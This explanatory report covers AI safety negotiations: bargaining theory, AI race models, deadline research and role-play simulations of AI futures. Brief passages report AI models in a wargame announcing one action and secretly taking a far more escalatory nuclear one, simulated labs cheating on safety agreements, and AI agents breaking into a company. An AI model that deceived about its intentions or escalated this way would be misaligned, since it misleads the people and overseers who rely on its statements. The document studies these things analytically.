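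In theory, talks should fail more often when there is less to share. One sentence in the abstract gives the opposite direction, but the proof and the data both support this one. If players always split the true amount equally, an informed player with $6 could pretend to have $5, hand over $2.50 and keep $3.50 instead of $3. To remove this temptation, talks where the informed player claims to have $5 have to fail at least one time in seven. Talks where the claim is $4 have to fail even more often, or players with $5 would pretend to have $4.

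| Amount to share | Rounds that failed | Failures predicted with equal splits | Uninformed player's average share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 71% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 52% | 57% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 46% | 43% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 31% | 29% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 27% | 14% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | $2.13 |

Failures fell as the amount grew, as predicted, but they never disappeared. Even in the last 20 rounds, after plenty of practice, 17% of the talks over $6 failed. An alternative prediction, that the uninformed player settles for $2 whenever there is $4 or more, fit the failures less well because it implied there would be none at those amounts. It fit the shares better, since $2 was the most common share when there was $5 or $6 to divide.

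Informed players benefited from their private information only when there was a lot to share. When there was $6 to split, those who reached a deal kept $3.87 on average. When there was $1, they kept only 37 cents, and most of the talks failed. An honest claim of having little sounds the same as a bluff, which is also the problem for the developer whose cost really is $8 million.

Camerer and colleagues also tried to predict failures from the players' behaviour. They recorded 34 features of each round, such as the gap between the two positions and the time since the last move. They trained a statistical model on seven of their eight sessions and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each session and at each second from the first to the eighth. After the first two seconds, behaviour predicted failures about as well as the amount did, and the two together did better than the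 amount alone. None of these predictions was very accurate, with scores below about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Frequent moves by the informed player predicted a deal as early as two seconds into the round. A wide gap predicted failure, as did players holding to different "fair" splits. Uninformed players did worse when they opened with tough demands. When they asked for $1 more at the start, the chance of a deal was about five percentage points lower, while their share in a deal was only 3.5 cents higher. Per round, they lost about 7 cents from fewer deals and gained about 2 cents from the larger share.

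These findings are correlations from silent ten-second negotiations over a few dollars, whereas ministries and AI companies have weeks and can explain themselves. Earlier experiments in which both sides had private information suggest that communication matters. According to Camerer and colleagues, people who could talk or exchange messages failed to agree less often than theory predicts, while people who could make only one offer behaved much as theory predicts. A regulator that issues a single take-it-or-leave-it demand may therefore miss deals it would have reached by talking.

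### When knowing more makes a race riskier

In the monitoring example, learning the developer's cost could only help the regulator. But information can do harm when the two sides are competitors who could each get ahead by cutting corners on safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

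If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leading team accepts a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. If each team knows only its own capability, a more capable team is always more careful, because it is likely to win anyway.

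Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

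The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, but no negotiator can arrange that, so the practical choice is between secrecy and openness among rivals. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that more knowledge increases the danger, but their results are mixed. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, openness lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

Under secrecy, a team cuts corners only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. Under openness, the leader cuts corners whenever the race is close, however capable it is. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak enough to cut corners becomes very small, while close races remain fairly common. Openness is therefore more dangerous in both rows with a μ of 2.

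In this model the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made winning partly a matter of luck. If two states have scores k1 and k2, where a score is again capability minus safety, the first state wins with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k1 − k2)))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. In nearly all the cases they studied, a more decisive race was more dangerous, because the same small sacrifice of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

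In their model, openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on m. With high enmity (0.9) and a μ of 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy if m is above 6, and safer if m is below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The American air force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. If the Soviet Union had let the Americans count its missiles, it might have avoided the race that it lost. Openness had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Everyone could see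 that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

Their example of safe secrecy is weaker. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, but the superpowers already had thousands and had little reason to race against it. A few chosen cases can't test the theory anyway. Still, the missile case supports Fearon's point, because a boast doesn't inform the other side if nobody can check it.

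Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, as new AI models usually do. Enmity should be lower between companies than between hostile states, because a company that launches a month after its rival still has customers. Their basic model assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's tests add to the danger, both sides took less care. That version is closer to AI, where several developers run powerful models at once.

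The risk of sharing information depends on who receives it and what it is about. In both models, the risk comes from rivals learning how close they are to each other. A developer that shows its capability results to a regulator in confidence does not create that risk unless the results leak. Neither model covers the discovery that an AI system is more dangerous than anyone thought, because both assume that teams already know exactly how likely a given level of caution is to end in disaster. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when states expect a disaster to harm them more. A developer that warns its rivals about a serious incident may therefore make them more careful, as long as the warning doesn't also reveal how far ahead the developer is.

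## Choosing a deadline and deciding whether to reveal it

Negotiators often can't find out what the other side is hiding, but they can usually propose an end date for the talks. The Pentagon did this when it gave Anthropic a 5:01 p.m. deadline. A side that wants a deadline has to decide how much time to allow, whether to reveal its own time limits, and what to do if there is no deal by then.

Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a business-school guide, treats deadlines and costs of delay as separate kinds of time pressure. A developer that loses $7 million a week can keep negotiating for as long as it is willing to pay, but once a final deadline passes, the two sides can no longer make a deal, however patient they are.

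### Why deals come at the last minute

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found in 1988 that agreements bunch in the last moments before a deadline, a pattern known as the *deadline effect*. In their experiments, anonymous pairs linked by computer had a fixed time to divide lottery tickets for cash prizes. The bunching varied much less across versions of the game than the terms of the agreements did. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

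Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test whether people settle late on purpose, rather than simply because they need the time. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth $1.25 in total. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either offer at least one more token or end the game, in which case both get nothing. If both care only about money and there is no deadline, the responder can keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 tokens, because the proposer would rather have one token than none. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, which the responder will accept for the same reason.

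Gneezy and colleagues had 96 people, mostly students in Boston, play this game 25 times each with changing partners. The last two columns of the table combine the players' average offers with the number of games that ended in a deal.

| Deadline | Games with a deal | Responder's average tokens in a deal | Proposer's average tokens per game | Responder's average tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
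| None | 87% | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Three minutes | 80% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| One minute | 78% | 10.5 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

The deadline helped the proposer, as the theory predicts, but the deals stayed much closer to an equal split than to 24 tokens for one side. It also reduced the players' combined earnings, because more games ended with nothing. With the one-minute deadline, the proposer earned about one token more per game than with no deadline, and the responder earned more than three tokens less.

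The timing suggests that proposers were waiting on purpose. Without a deadline, 42% of the deals came within 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, only 15% did, and 76% came in the last 20 seconds. Responders usually accepted the final offer within a few seconds, so the proposers caused the delay.

In a second experiment with 63 people, the proposer could switch from one responder to another. With a three-minute deadline, the average accepted offer fell to 8.5 tokens, and to 7.1 in the last five games, when the players had more experience. All but one of the 225 games ended in a deal. A developer that can take its model to another country's testing institute is in a similar position to this proposer, and a deadline further strengthens the developer's position.

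### Whether to set a deadline

The proposer in these games benefited because it controlled the last offer. A regulator that announces a deadline and then waits for the developer's proposal may give the developer this advantage. To benefit from the deadline, the regulator should have a complete offer ready to make shortly before the date, leaving the developer's managers just enough time to approve it.

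A deadline can also stop the other side from stalling. Even an arbitrary date can do this, according to *Get Time on Your Side* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, which draws on research by Don Moore. The Program's *Famous Negotiations Cases* gives the example of the 1998 American basketball lockout. After six months of talks, the team owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless there was a deal by 7 January 1999. The players agreed on 6 January, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. The date was largely arbitrary, but the owners had publicly committed to it. One case can't show how much of the result came from the deadline, since the owners may also have been better able to survive a lost season.

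A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence the other side wants to avoid. Under the American order on AI testing, a developer that lets the date pass can still release its model, so a deadline puts little pressure on it. A deadline for a government contract puts more pressure on the developer, because it loses the contract if it doesn't sign.

### How long to make it

*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), by the economists William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, analyzes how a deadline affects talks in which only one side knows what a deal is worth. The other side makes all the offers and can change them at any moment.

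Suppose a regulator has to approve a launch and asks the developer to pay for safety monitoring in return. The launch could be worth anything from zero to $100 million to the developer, with all values equally likely, and only the developer knows the figure. Each day of delay takes about 1% off the value. If ten days pass without a deal, the launch is off and both sides get nothing. The talks then go as follows:

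1. Both sides look ahead to the last moment, when the regulator can make one final demand. It will ask for half of the highest value that still seems possible. If it had to make that demand on the first day, it would ask for $50 million.
2. Before then, as in the monitoring example, the developer expects better terms after a refusal, so it compares today's demand with the lower one it expects tomorrow.
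3. A developer with a very valuable launch loses the most from each day's delay, so it agrees first. As the days pass without a deal, the regulator concludes that the launch must be worth less and lowers its demand.
4. The demand starts at about $45.2 million and falls to $40.5 million over the ten days. Developers whose launch is worth more than $81 million agree along the way.
5. At the deadline, every developer whose launch is worth between $40.5 million and $81 million accepts at once. They had been waiting for a lower demand, and now there won't be one. The rest refuse.

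Despite the early bargaining, the regulator gets $22.6 million on average, exactly what it would have got by staying silent until the last day. With a 30-day deadline it would get only $18.5 million, so the side that makes the offers would prefer the shortest possible deadline.

The consequences of missing the deadline matter as much as its length. Suppose that missing the deadline sends the case to an arbitrator instead of canceling the launch. The arbitrator finds out what the launch is worth and awards the regulator 80% of that, with the rest going to legal costs. The regulator now loses little if the developer refuses, so it asks for more. If it could make only one demand on the first day, it would ask for $83 million instead of $50 million.

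| Time allowed | Outcome without a deal | Talks that end in a deal | Share of those deals made at the last moment | Share of the launch's value the two sides keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One immediate offer | Launch canceled | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| One immediate offer | Arbitration | 17% | 100% | 86% |
| 10 days | Launch canceled | 59% | 68% | 77% |
| 10 days | Arbitration | 27% | 55% | 82% |
| 30 days | Launch canceled | 75% | 33% | 81% |
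| 30 days | Arbitration | 45% | 24% | 78% |
| 60 days | Launch canceled | 90% | 11% | 86% |
| 60 days | Arbitration | 69% | 9% | 79% |

At every deadline length, the worse disagreement point leads to more deals, and a larger share of them come at the last moment. The regulator has more to lose from a refusal, so it makes a final demand that more developers can accept.

The last column counts the value of both deals and arbitration awards, minus the losses from delay. With arbitration, the two sides keep 86% of the value if there is only one immediate offer, 78% with 30 days and 79% with 60. More time lets the regulator's demand fall, which produces more deals, but it also postpones the deals and awards that come at the end. In this example the postponement does more harm at first, but beyond about a month the extra deals start to outweigh it. If failed talks lead to cancellation instead,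 more time helps throughout. Fuchs and Skrzypacz therefore conclude that efficiency doesn't simply rise or fall with deadline length. They also find that a worse disagreement point can make talks of intermediate length more efficient, as it does here at 30 and 60 days.

A legislator should still be careful about choosing cancellation to encourage agreement. With a ten-day deadline, 41% of the launches would never happen, including some worth $40 million. The bargaining model also leaves out any harm to the public from an AI model the regulator hasn't tested, and it assumes both sides know the deadline is firm.

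The time people need to prepare sets a more practical limit. The small regulator's office from the earlier example needs four weeks for each counter-offer, so in a 30-day negotiation it can reply once, while the developer can reply four times. With a 14-day deadline, the office could not prepare a counter-offer and could only accept or refuse the developer's proposal.

The expiry date on a single offer is a separate choice. Researchers whose bargaining model is described in INSEAD Knowledge advise against leaving an offer open for long, because people tend to use all the time they get to look for something better and then take the best offer they have found. *On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations* analyses a buyer who visits two sellers in turn, and finds that short expiry dates keep the sellers from competing directly. A ministry choosing between two AI suppliers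 should therefore ask the first to keep its offer open until the second has replied.

### Whether to reveal one's own deadline

Sometimes only one side has a deadline. A regulator's budget may expire at the end of the week, or a minister may need a deal to announce at a summit. Many negotiators would keep such a deadline secret because they fear the other side would wait them out.

Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argued that keeping a final deadline secret is a mistake. As the Program on Negotiation describes his research, even experienced negotiators expected a deadline to hurt them by forcing them to concede too soon, but those who credibly revealed a final deadline tended to get better results. Those who expected to be hurt had overlooked that one side's deadline ends the talks for both.

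In the earlier example of twenty more days of testing, any price between $20 million and $60 million left both sides better off. Suppose the developer opens at $60 million and plans to come down to $40 million over four weeks, but the regulator has to finish in one. If the regulator keeps its deadline secret, the developer won't hurry and will have come down only to $55 million when the week ends. The regulator must then accept $55 million or get nothing. If the developer knew about the deadline, it would have to make its concessions within the week, because it would also lose the deal if the week ended without an agreement.

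The argument for revealing a deadline doesn't apply to costs of delay. If the regulator reveals that each extra week costs it $2 million, the developer can keep talking while the regulator pays. In Rubinstein's model, the side that loses more by waiting gets worse terms. So the regulator should reveal that it has to stop on Friday, but not how much the delay is costing it.

*Bargaining with Deadlines*, a theoretical model of negotiating software, also suggests that secrecy offers little protection. Each agent has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. Both wait, because making an offer would suggest that the agent making it has a deadline soon. When the earlier deadline arrives, the agent that has it concedes everything, even though the other agent never discovered the date. People don't behave this rigidly, and in the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues many made or accepted offers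 long before the deadline.

In Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, the deadline hurt the responder even though both players knew about it. This doesn't contradict Moore, because they compared a known deadline with no deadline, whereas he compared a known deadline with a secret one. A side that has to stop on Friday can't choose to have no deadline, but Gneezy and colleagues' result still suggests a risk in revealing the date. If the other side controls the last offer, it may wait until Friday afternoon to make it. A negotiator who reveals a deadline should therefore ask for a full offer well before it, or be the one to prepare the last offer.

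An AI regulator often has worse alternatives to a deal than a developer, so it matters whether revealing a deadline also helps the weaker side. Gino and Moore tested this in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*. They varied the time pressure on each negotiator, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives were. They reported that negotiators gained from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were good or bad.

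The published version is Gino and Moore (2008), *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*. Moore wrote in a note dated 1 June 2024 that Francesca Gino had conducted the study and collected and analysed the data, so he can't vouch for the data first-hand. He posted the note on a website where authors explain where their data came from and whether they have decided to retract a paper. The materials and data are public, so others can check the analysis, but until someone repeats the experiment, the study is weak evidence that revealing a deadline helps the weaker side.

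The mechanism gives some reason to expect that it would, as long as the stronger side also wants the deal. If the developer's outside option is almost as good as a deal with the regulator, it would lose little if the talks ended on Friday, so it has little reason to hurry. The regulator should therefore first work out what the developer would lose if the talks ended that day.

### What haste does to a deal

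In *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) combined the results of earlier studies and found that negotiators under high time pressure made more concessions, cooperated more and were more likely to reach agreement. Pressure changed their strategies more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was tough and inflexible. It also increased cooperation less when negotiators had an incentive to perform well.

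Time pressure can lead to worse deals even if it produces more concessions. In two experiments, the psychologist Carsten De Dreu (2003) found that negotiators under time pressure relied more on stereotypes of the other side and were slower to drop the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They also reached deals worth less to the two sides combined.

These findings are consistent because negotiators can make concessions without finding the trades that would make a deal more valuable. In the testing example, keeping the results confidential for three months would add $6 million to the surplus. Two negotiators in a hurry might each give way on price until they agree on $40 million, but they miss that gain if neither asks about confidentiality. Their haste would look successful if we counted concessions or agreements, but the loss would show up if we added up the value of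 the deal.

Whether time pressure makes agreement more likely is less certain. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) found that first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at different levels of pressure, but more talks failed under high pressure. The rise in failures was greater for pairs whose first proposals conflicted more. The deals they did reach were less often equal splits. Gneezy and colleagues' data also show fewer deals with a deadline than without one.

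The results may differ partly because the researchers counted different things as time pressure. Stuhlmacher and colleagues combined several kinds, while Karagözoğlu and Kocher studied only deadlines. A negotiator who loses money every minute can stop the loss by conceding, but one with a deadline may wait, hoping the other side concedes first. If both wait, they can run out of time. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on a tight deadline to produce an agreement when the two sides are still far apart.

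Peace talks are closer to AI negotiations in complexity. Marco Pinfari compared several in *Time to Agree* (2011) and linked low time pressure to broader agreements when the talks were complex. The comparison can't establish that low time pressure caused the broader agreements, because mediators may set tight deadlines for talks that are already going badly. But like the experiments, it suggests that haste is likely to damage deals with many connected parts.

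A deadline can also affect when the two sides make their first offer. *Good things come to those who wait (2013)* reports experiments in which pairs who made the first offer late in the talks reached more creative agreements, which better met both sides' interests. A developer and a regulator with 30 days to agree on testing could spend the first ten asking what each needs before making offers, but with only three days they would probably start with an offer.

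### Whether to extend

If the deadline arrives without a deal, the two sides may disagree about whether to extend the talks. In the testing example, a deal has a surplus of $40 million, and each week of talks costs the developer $7 million and the regulator $500,000. An extra week is worth the combined cost if it gives them at least a 19% chance of a deal they would otherwise lose. But if they expect to split the surplus equally, the developer needs a 35% chance to justify its share of the cost, while the regulator needs only 2.5%. The regulator will therefore nearly always want to extend, so the developer can learn little from its request about how close the talks are to success.

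An extension does more harm before it is granted, if the sides expect it. In the example of the launch worth up to $100 million, suppose the developer is sure that the regulator will extend a ten-day deadline to 30 days. The developer will behave from the first day as though the deadline were 30 days. The regulator's opening demand falls from $45.2 million to $37 million, and few of the deals that the sides would have made on the tenth day will happen then.

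Extending the deadline makes more sense when something has changed, such as a surprising test result or a new proposal that the lawyers haven't read. A short extension for one named issue, with everything else already signed, gives the sides less reason to reopen the rest. If nothing has changed, another week will probably produce the same positions, unless one side has been holding back its best offer. That side will then wait until the new deadline to make it.

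### From students to ministries

Most of this evidence comes from small, simple negotiations. In Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, players divided $1.25 at a time, and in Camerer and colleagues' study, they had ten seconds to reach a deal. *When Waiting Pays*, published by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports experiments in which students and more than 400 online participants bargained over goods such as mugs and USB drives. An unexpected delay made people more likely to buy, and a delay of 90 seconds sometimes raised the price. A ministry that has spent three months on a testing agreement might also become more attached to it, but experiments this small can't show how much more.

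Unlike these players, institutional negotiators usually have many issues to settle, professional reasons to do well, and superiors who must approve the result. Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that complexity and incentives both weaken some effects of time pressure, so time pressure may increase concessions less between a ministry and a developer than in the laboratory. The damage to complex deals could be larger, though, because there are more possible trades to miss. Abramson, who has worked in dispute resolution for more than three decades, was astonished at how few studies explain what to do when time is short.

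The deadline effect probably carries over from experiments to real negotiations, since lawyers with real clients also settle just before trial, and unions and employers just before a contract expires. The benefit of revealing a deadline is harder to transfer, because players in an experiment know the researcher will enforce the deadline, while a ministry has to persuade the other side that its date is real. After the White House repeatedly postponed its AI order, a company had little reason to make its best offer before the next date.

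## Rehearsing the talks in role-play

In most experiments on deadlines, strangers divide a few dollars and don't deal with each other again. Negotiators who want practice closer to real talks can use a *role-play simulation*, in which people or AI models play governments and companies negotiating in a scenario. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox argue in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties at once and nobody can list all the moves open to them.

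Some evidence suggests that role-play helps people predict what others will do. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices did badly when they tried to predict decisions in a conflict by imagining themselves in each party's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other predicted the real decisions much better. A regulator may therefore learn more about a developer's likely reaction by asking colleagues to play the developer than by discussing it in a meeting. The researchers could check those predictions against real decisions, but nobody can yet do that for a role-play about AI in 2035.

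### How to build one

Suppose a regulator wants to rehearse the dispute over whether to test a model for twenty more days. Every player gets the same public briefing, which contains each side's opening position and the rule that the model goes on sale on schedule if there is no deal. Each player also gets a private briefing and can make secret moves.

| Role | Private briefing | A possible secret move |
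|---|---|---|
| Developer's chief negotiator | Each extra day costs $1 million, and a foreign government has offered a contract worth $25 million | Accept the foreign contract |
| Developer's head of safety | An internal test suggests that the model can get round one of its safeguards | Warn the regulator |
| Regulator | Each extra day prevents $3 million of harm, but the testers must start on another model on Friday | Prepare an emergency order |
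| Rival developer | Its own model will be ready in two weeks | Bring its launch forward |

A private briefing should tell players what they know and want, but not when to give way, because otherwise the designer has decided the result in advance. Players may disagree even about the facts in the public briefing, because people tend to interpret the same material differently depending on their role.

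In each round of talks, the players negotiate for perhaps 20 minutes, and then each side writes down its moves before seeing anyone else's. The sides announce some moves to everybody and give the secret ones only to the referee, who works out what happens when all the moves take effect together. If, for example, the regulator issues an emergency order and the referee thinks it has a 60% chance of surviving in court, the order stands on a roll of 5 or more on a ten-sided die.

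In the debriefing, the referee reveals the secret moves and hidden facts. The regulator might discover that the head of safety wanted to warn it but could not find a way to do so privately. Avin and colleagues also ask players to record where they disagreed with the referee, which helps correct the referee's biases.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a survey of 16 specialists in crisis exercises that Epstein worked on. The specialists agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and debriefing are important, but did not consider realism essential. A designer who is short of time should therefore cut scenario detail before cutting the debriefing.

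### From free play to a structured game

The best-documented role-play about AI is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of an exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In the early version, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The facilitator, who was also the referee, sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players were supposed to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions was meant to be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

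In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment had reached 17.1%, and somebody had built artificial general intelligence. Sources in the game were anywhere from 25% to 75% confident that it was safe.

By 2020 the designers had run more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. The free-form games covered topics from espionage to religion, which made it hard to find patterns. The designers therefore wrote a more structured version with eight roles: the president and defence minister of China, the president and defence secretary of the United States, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Alphabet and Tencent. Each player received one sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

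Each organisation had a limited amount of AI talent to put into research or products, in public or in secret. Players rolled one die for each unit of talent they put into a project. A diagram called the "technology tree" showed which discoveries they needed before they could attempt others.

Later versions of the role-play limited each team to two policy actions per turn. A government team that used one action to win an election and the other to compete with its rival had none left for regulating AI. Real agencies with few staff face a similar choice.

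Adding structure makes games easier to compare, but it also puts more of the designers' assumptions into the rules. For example, the designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to make the game more dramatic. They later found, to their dismay, that the faster pace was more accurate.

A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. A three-hour version exists, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that their attempts to shorten the game had not worked. He also said that online players tended to lose interest or answer their emails.

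### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Think tanks and charities hosted seven games, university courses another seven and AI companies four. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members pay unusual attention to AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. No host is listed as a government body, although three are listed as "other".

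The review relies largely on the memories of three facilitators, all of whom had helped to design the game. They filled in a form about the events of the game for only 17 of the 43 games, and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter. Each of them listed what they had learned, and a fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led a session in which they grouped their answers. The review describes most patterns with words such as "often" and "usually", so a reader can't tell whether a pattern appeared in 25 games or 40.

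The games' designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and players rarely acted early enough. In most games the companies advanced faster than the governments could respond. Some government players were still working on misinformation while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale. A score for global stability, which began at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Because the rules favored this outcome, the games don't show that real governments are bound to fall behind.

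Teams also hid a lot from each other. Company players often stressed safety to governments while giving it little priority in their own research. Spies stole so many algorithms and model weights that a company could lose its lead late in the game without knowing about the theft. Audits could have reduced some of this secrecy, but players rarely prioritized them.

Races often led to last-minute talks between the United States and China. These talks usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When they did produce a hurried agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

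In a few games, the players agreed to slow AI development or to build the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the players had put little work into verification. Usually, at least one team with a strong research programme cheated.

Haste may have caused some of these failures, but the rules could have produced them too. Players know the session will end soon, so a team that cheats on the last turn has no punishment to fear. The facilitator's secret question also reminds every team that it can cheat. A designer could test the effect of the ending by rolling a die after each late turn to decide whether the game continues, so nobody knows which turn is last.

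According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the danger early, building trust over several years and then agreeing on strict verification. This fits the theory of commitment problems, since a promise is safer when others can check it and anyone who breaks it would lose future benefits. But good agreements were rare, so the facilitators had few examples to learn from.

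Strikingly, no team in the role-play games ever delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players already worried about AI risk. The players may have wanted to see how the game ended after four hours of play, but real developers would also have strong reasons to launch after years of work.

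### AI models as players

AI models can play many more turns than people without getting tired, and they write down their reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. The companies that made them have all since released newer models.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions at the same time, and these did not have to match what they had announced. Occasionally the computer replaced one side's action with a more violent one, as if by accident, and told only that side. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 meant nuclear threats or alerts, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 full nuclear war.

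Nine games had no stated end date and twelve did. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without an end date | Wins with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between games without an end date and games with one. Its median peak on the violence scale rose from 175 to 900, while Claude's stayed around 850. In one game with an end date, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear step on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional operation. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war.

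Half of the games with an end date finished within two turns of it, which resembles the deadline effect among people. But the experiment can't show that the end dates caused the change in play. Payne built them into particular scenarios, so games with an end date also had different stories and stakes. The opponents differed too. GPT-5.2 faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight games with an end date but in only one of its four games without one.

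In its games against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three without an end date and won all three with one, so differences between opponents can't explain the whole difference in results. But there were very few games, and even if end dates made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would be split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

These games are a poor substitute for talks about AI safety. Every game produced a winner, so there is no agreement rate to measure. The models also never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, whereas human negotiators routinely make concessions. Payne cites an earlier study in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

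For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluate AI for foreign policy work. A ministry can use AI players to find mistakes in a scenario cheaply, but it can't use them to predict how people will bargain until more researchers compare models with human negotiators in the same scenario.

### AI models as referees

The referee can affect a game as much as any player. Epstein tested this on an exercise from the Long Game Project, an Australian organisation he belongs to. The exercise covers a single crisis, the break-in by AI agents at the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026. It has six turns of one month each, whereas Intelligence Rising covers years of competition. The seven roles include the AI lab, the investigators, a regulator and rival labs, and the players argue over what the investigators can prove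 about the agents' intentions.

Epstein used nine games with 378 actions in total. The players followed a fixed script and he kept the dice rolls the same, so any change in the results had to come from the referee. He compared a fixed rulebook with AI referees that could adjust the rulebook's number for each action or set their own. The AI referees ran on Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When the same AI refereed the same actions again, it changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes if it had started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% if it had set its own. Switching from one AI to the other added only about three percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, which could be chance. The referee's freedom therefore affected the consistency of the outcomes more than the choice of AI did.

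These changes may not show up in a total. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and most of the AI referees changed how often it appeared.

This is evidence of inconsistency, not bias. Showing that a referee favours developers over regulators, for example, would require knowing the correct rulings, and a role-play has none. The study also hasn't been peer reviewed and didn't test human referees. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also relied heavily on personal judgement, but nobody has measured how often they would have changed their minds.

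A designer can reduce the problem by setting the odds of common actions in advance and asking the referee to write down a reason for departing from them. If a conclusion depends on only a few rulings, a second referee should redo those rulings without seeing the originals.

### What a role-play can show

One game is enough to show that an agreement has a loophole. In one example from Intelligence Rising, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then secretly carries on. A ministry could ask a team to find ways around its own draft agreement, then fix any loopholes the team finds. It could also note which facts its negotiators kept asking for, since the negotiators will probably need those facts in the real talks.

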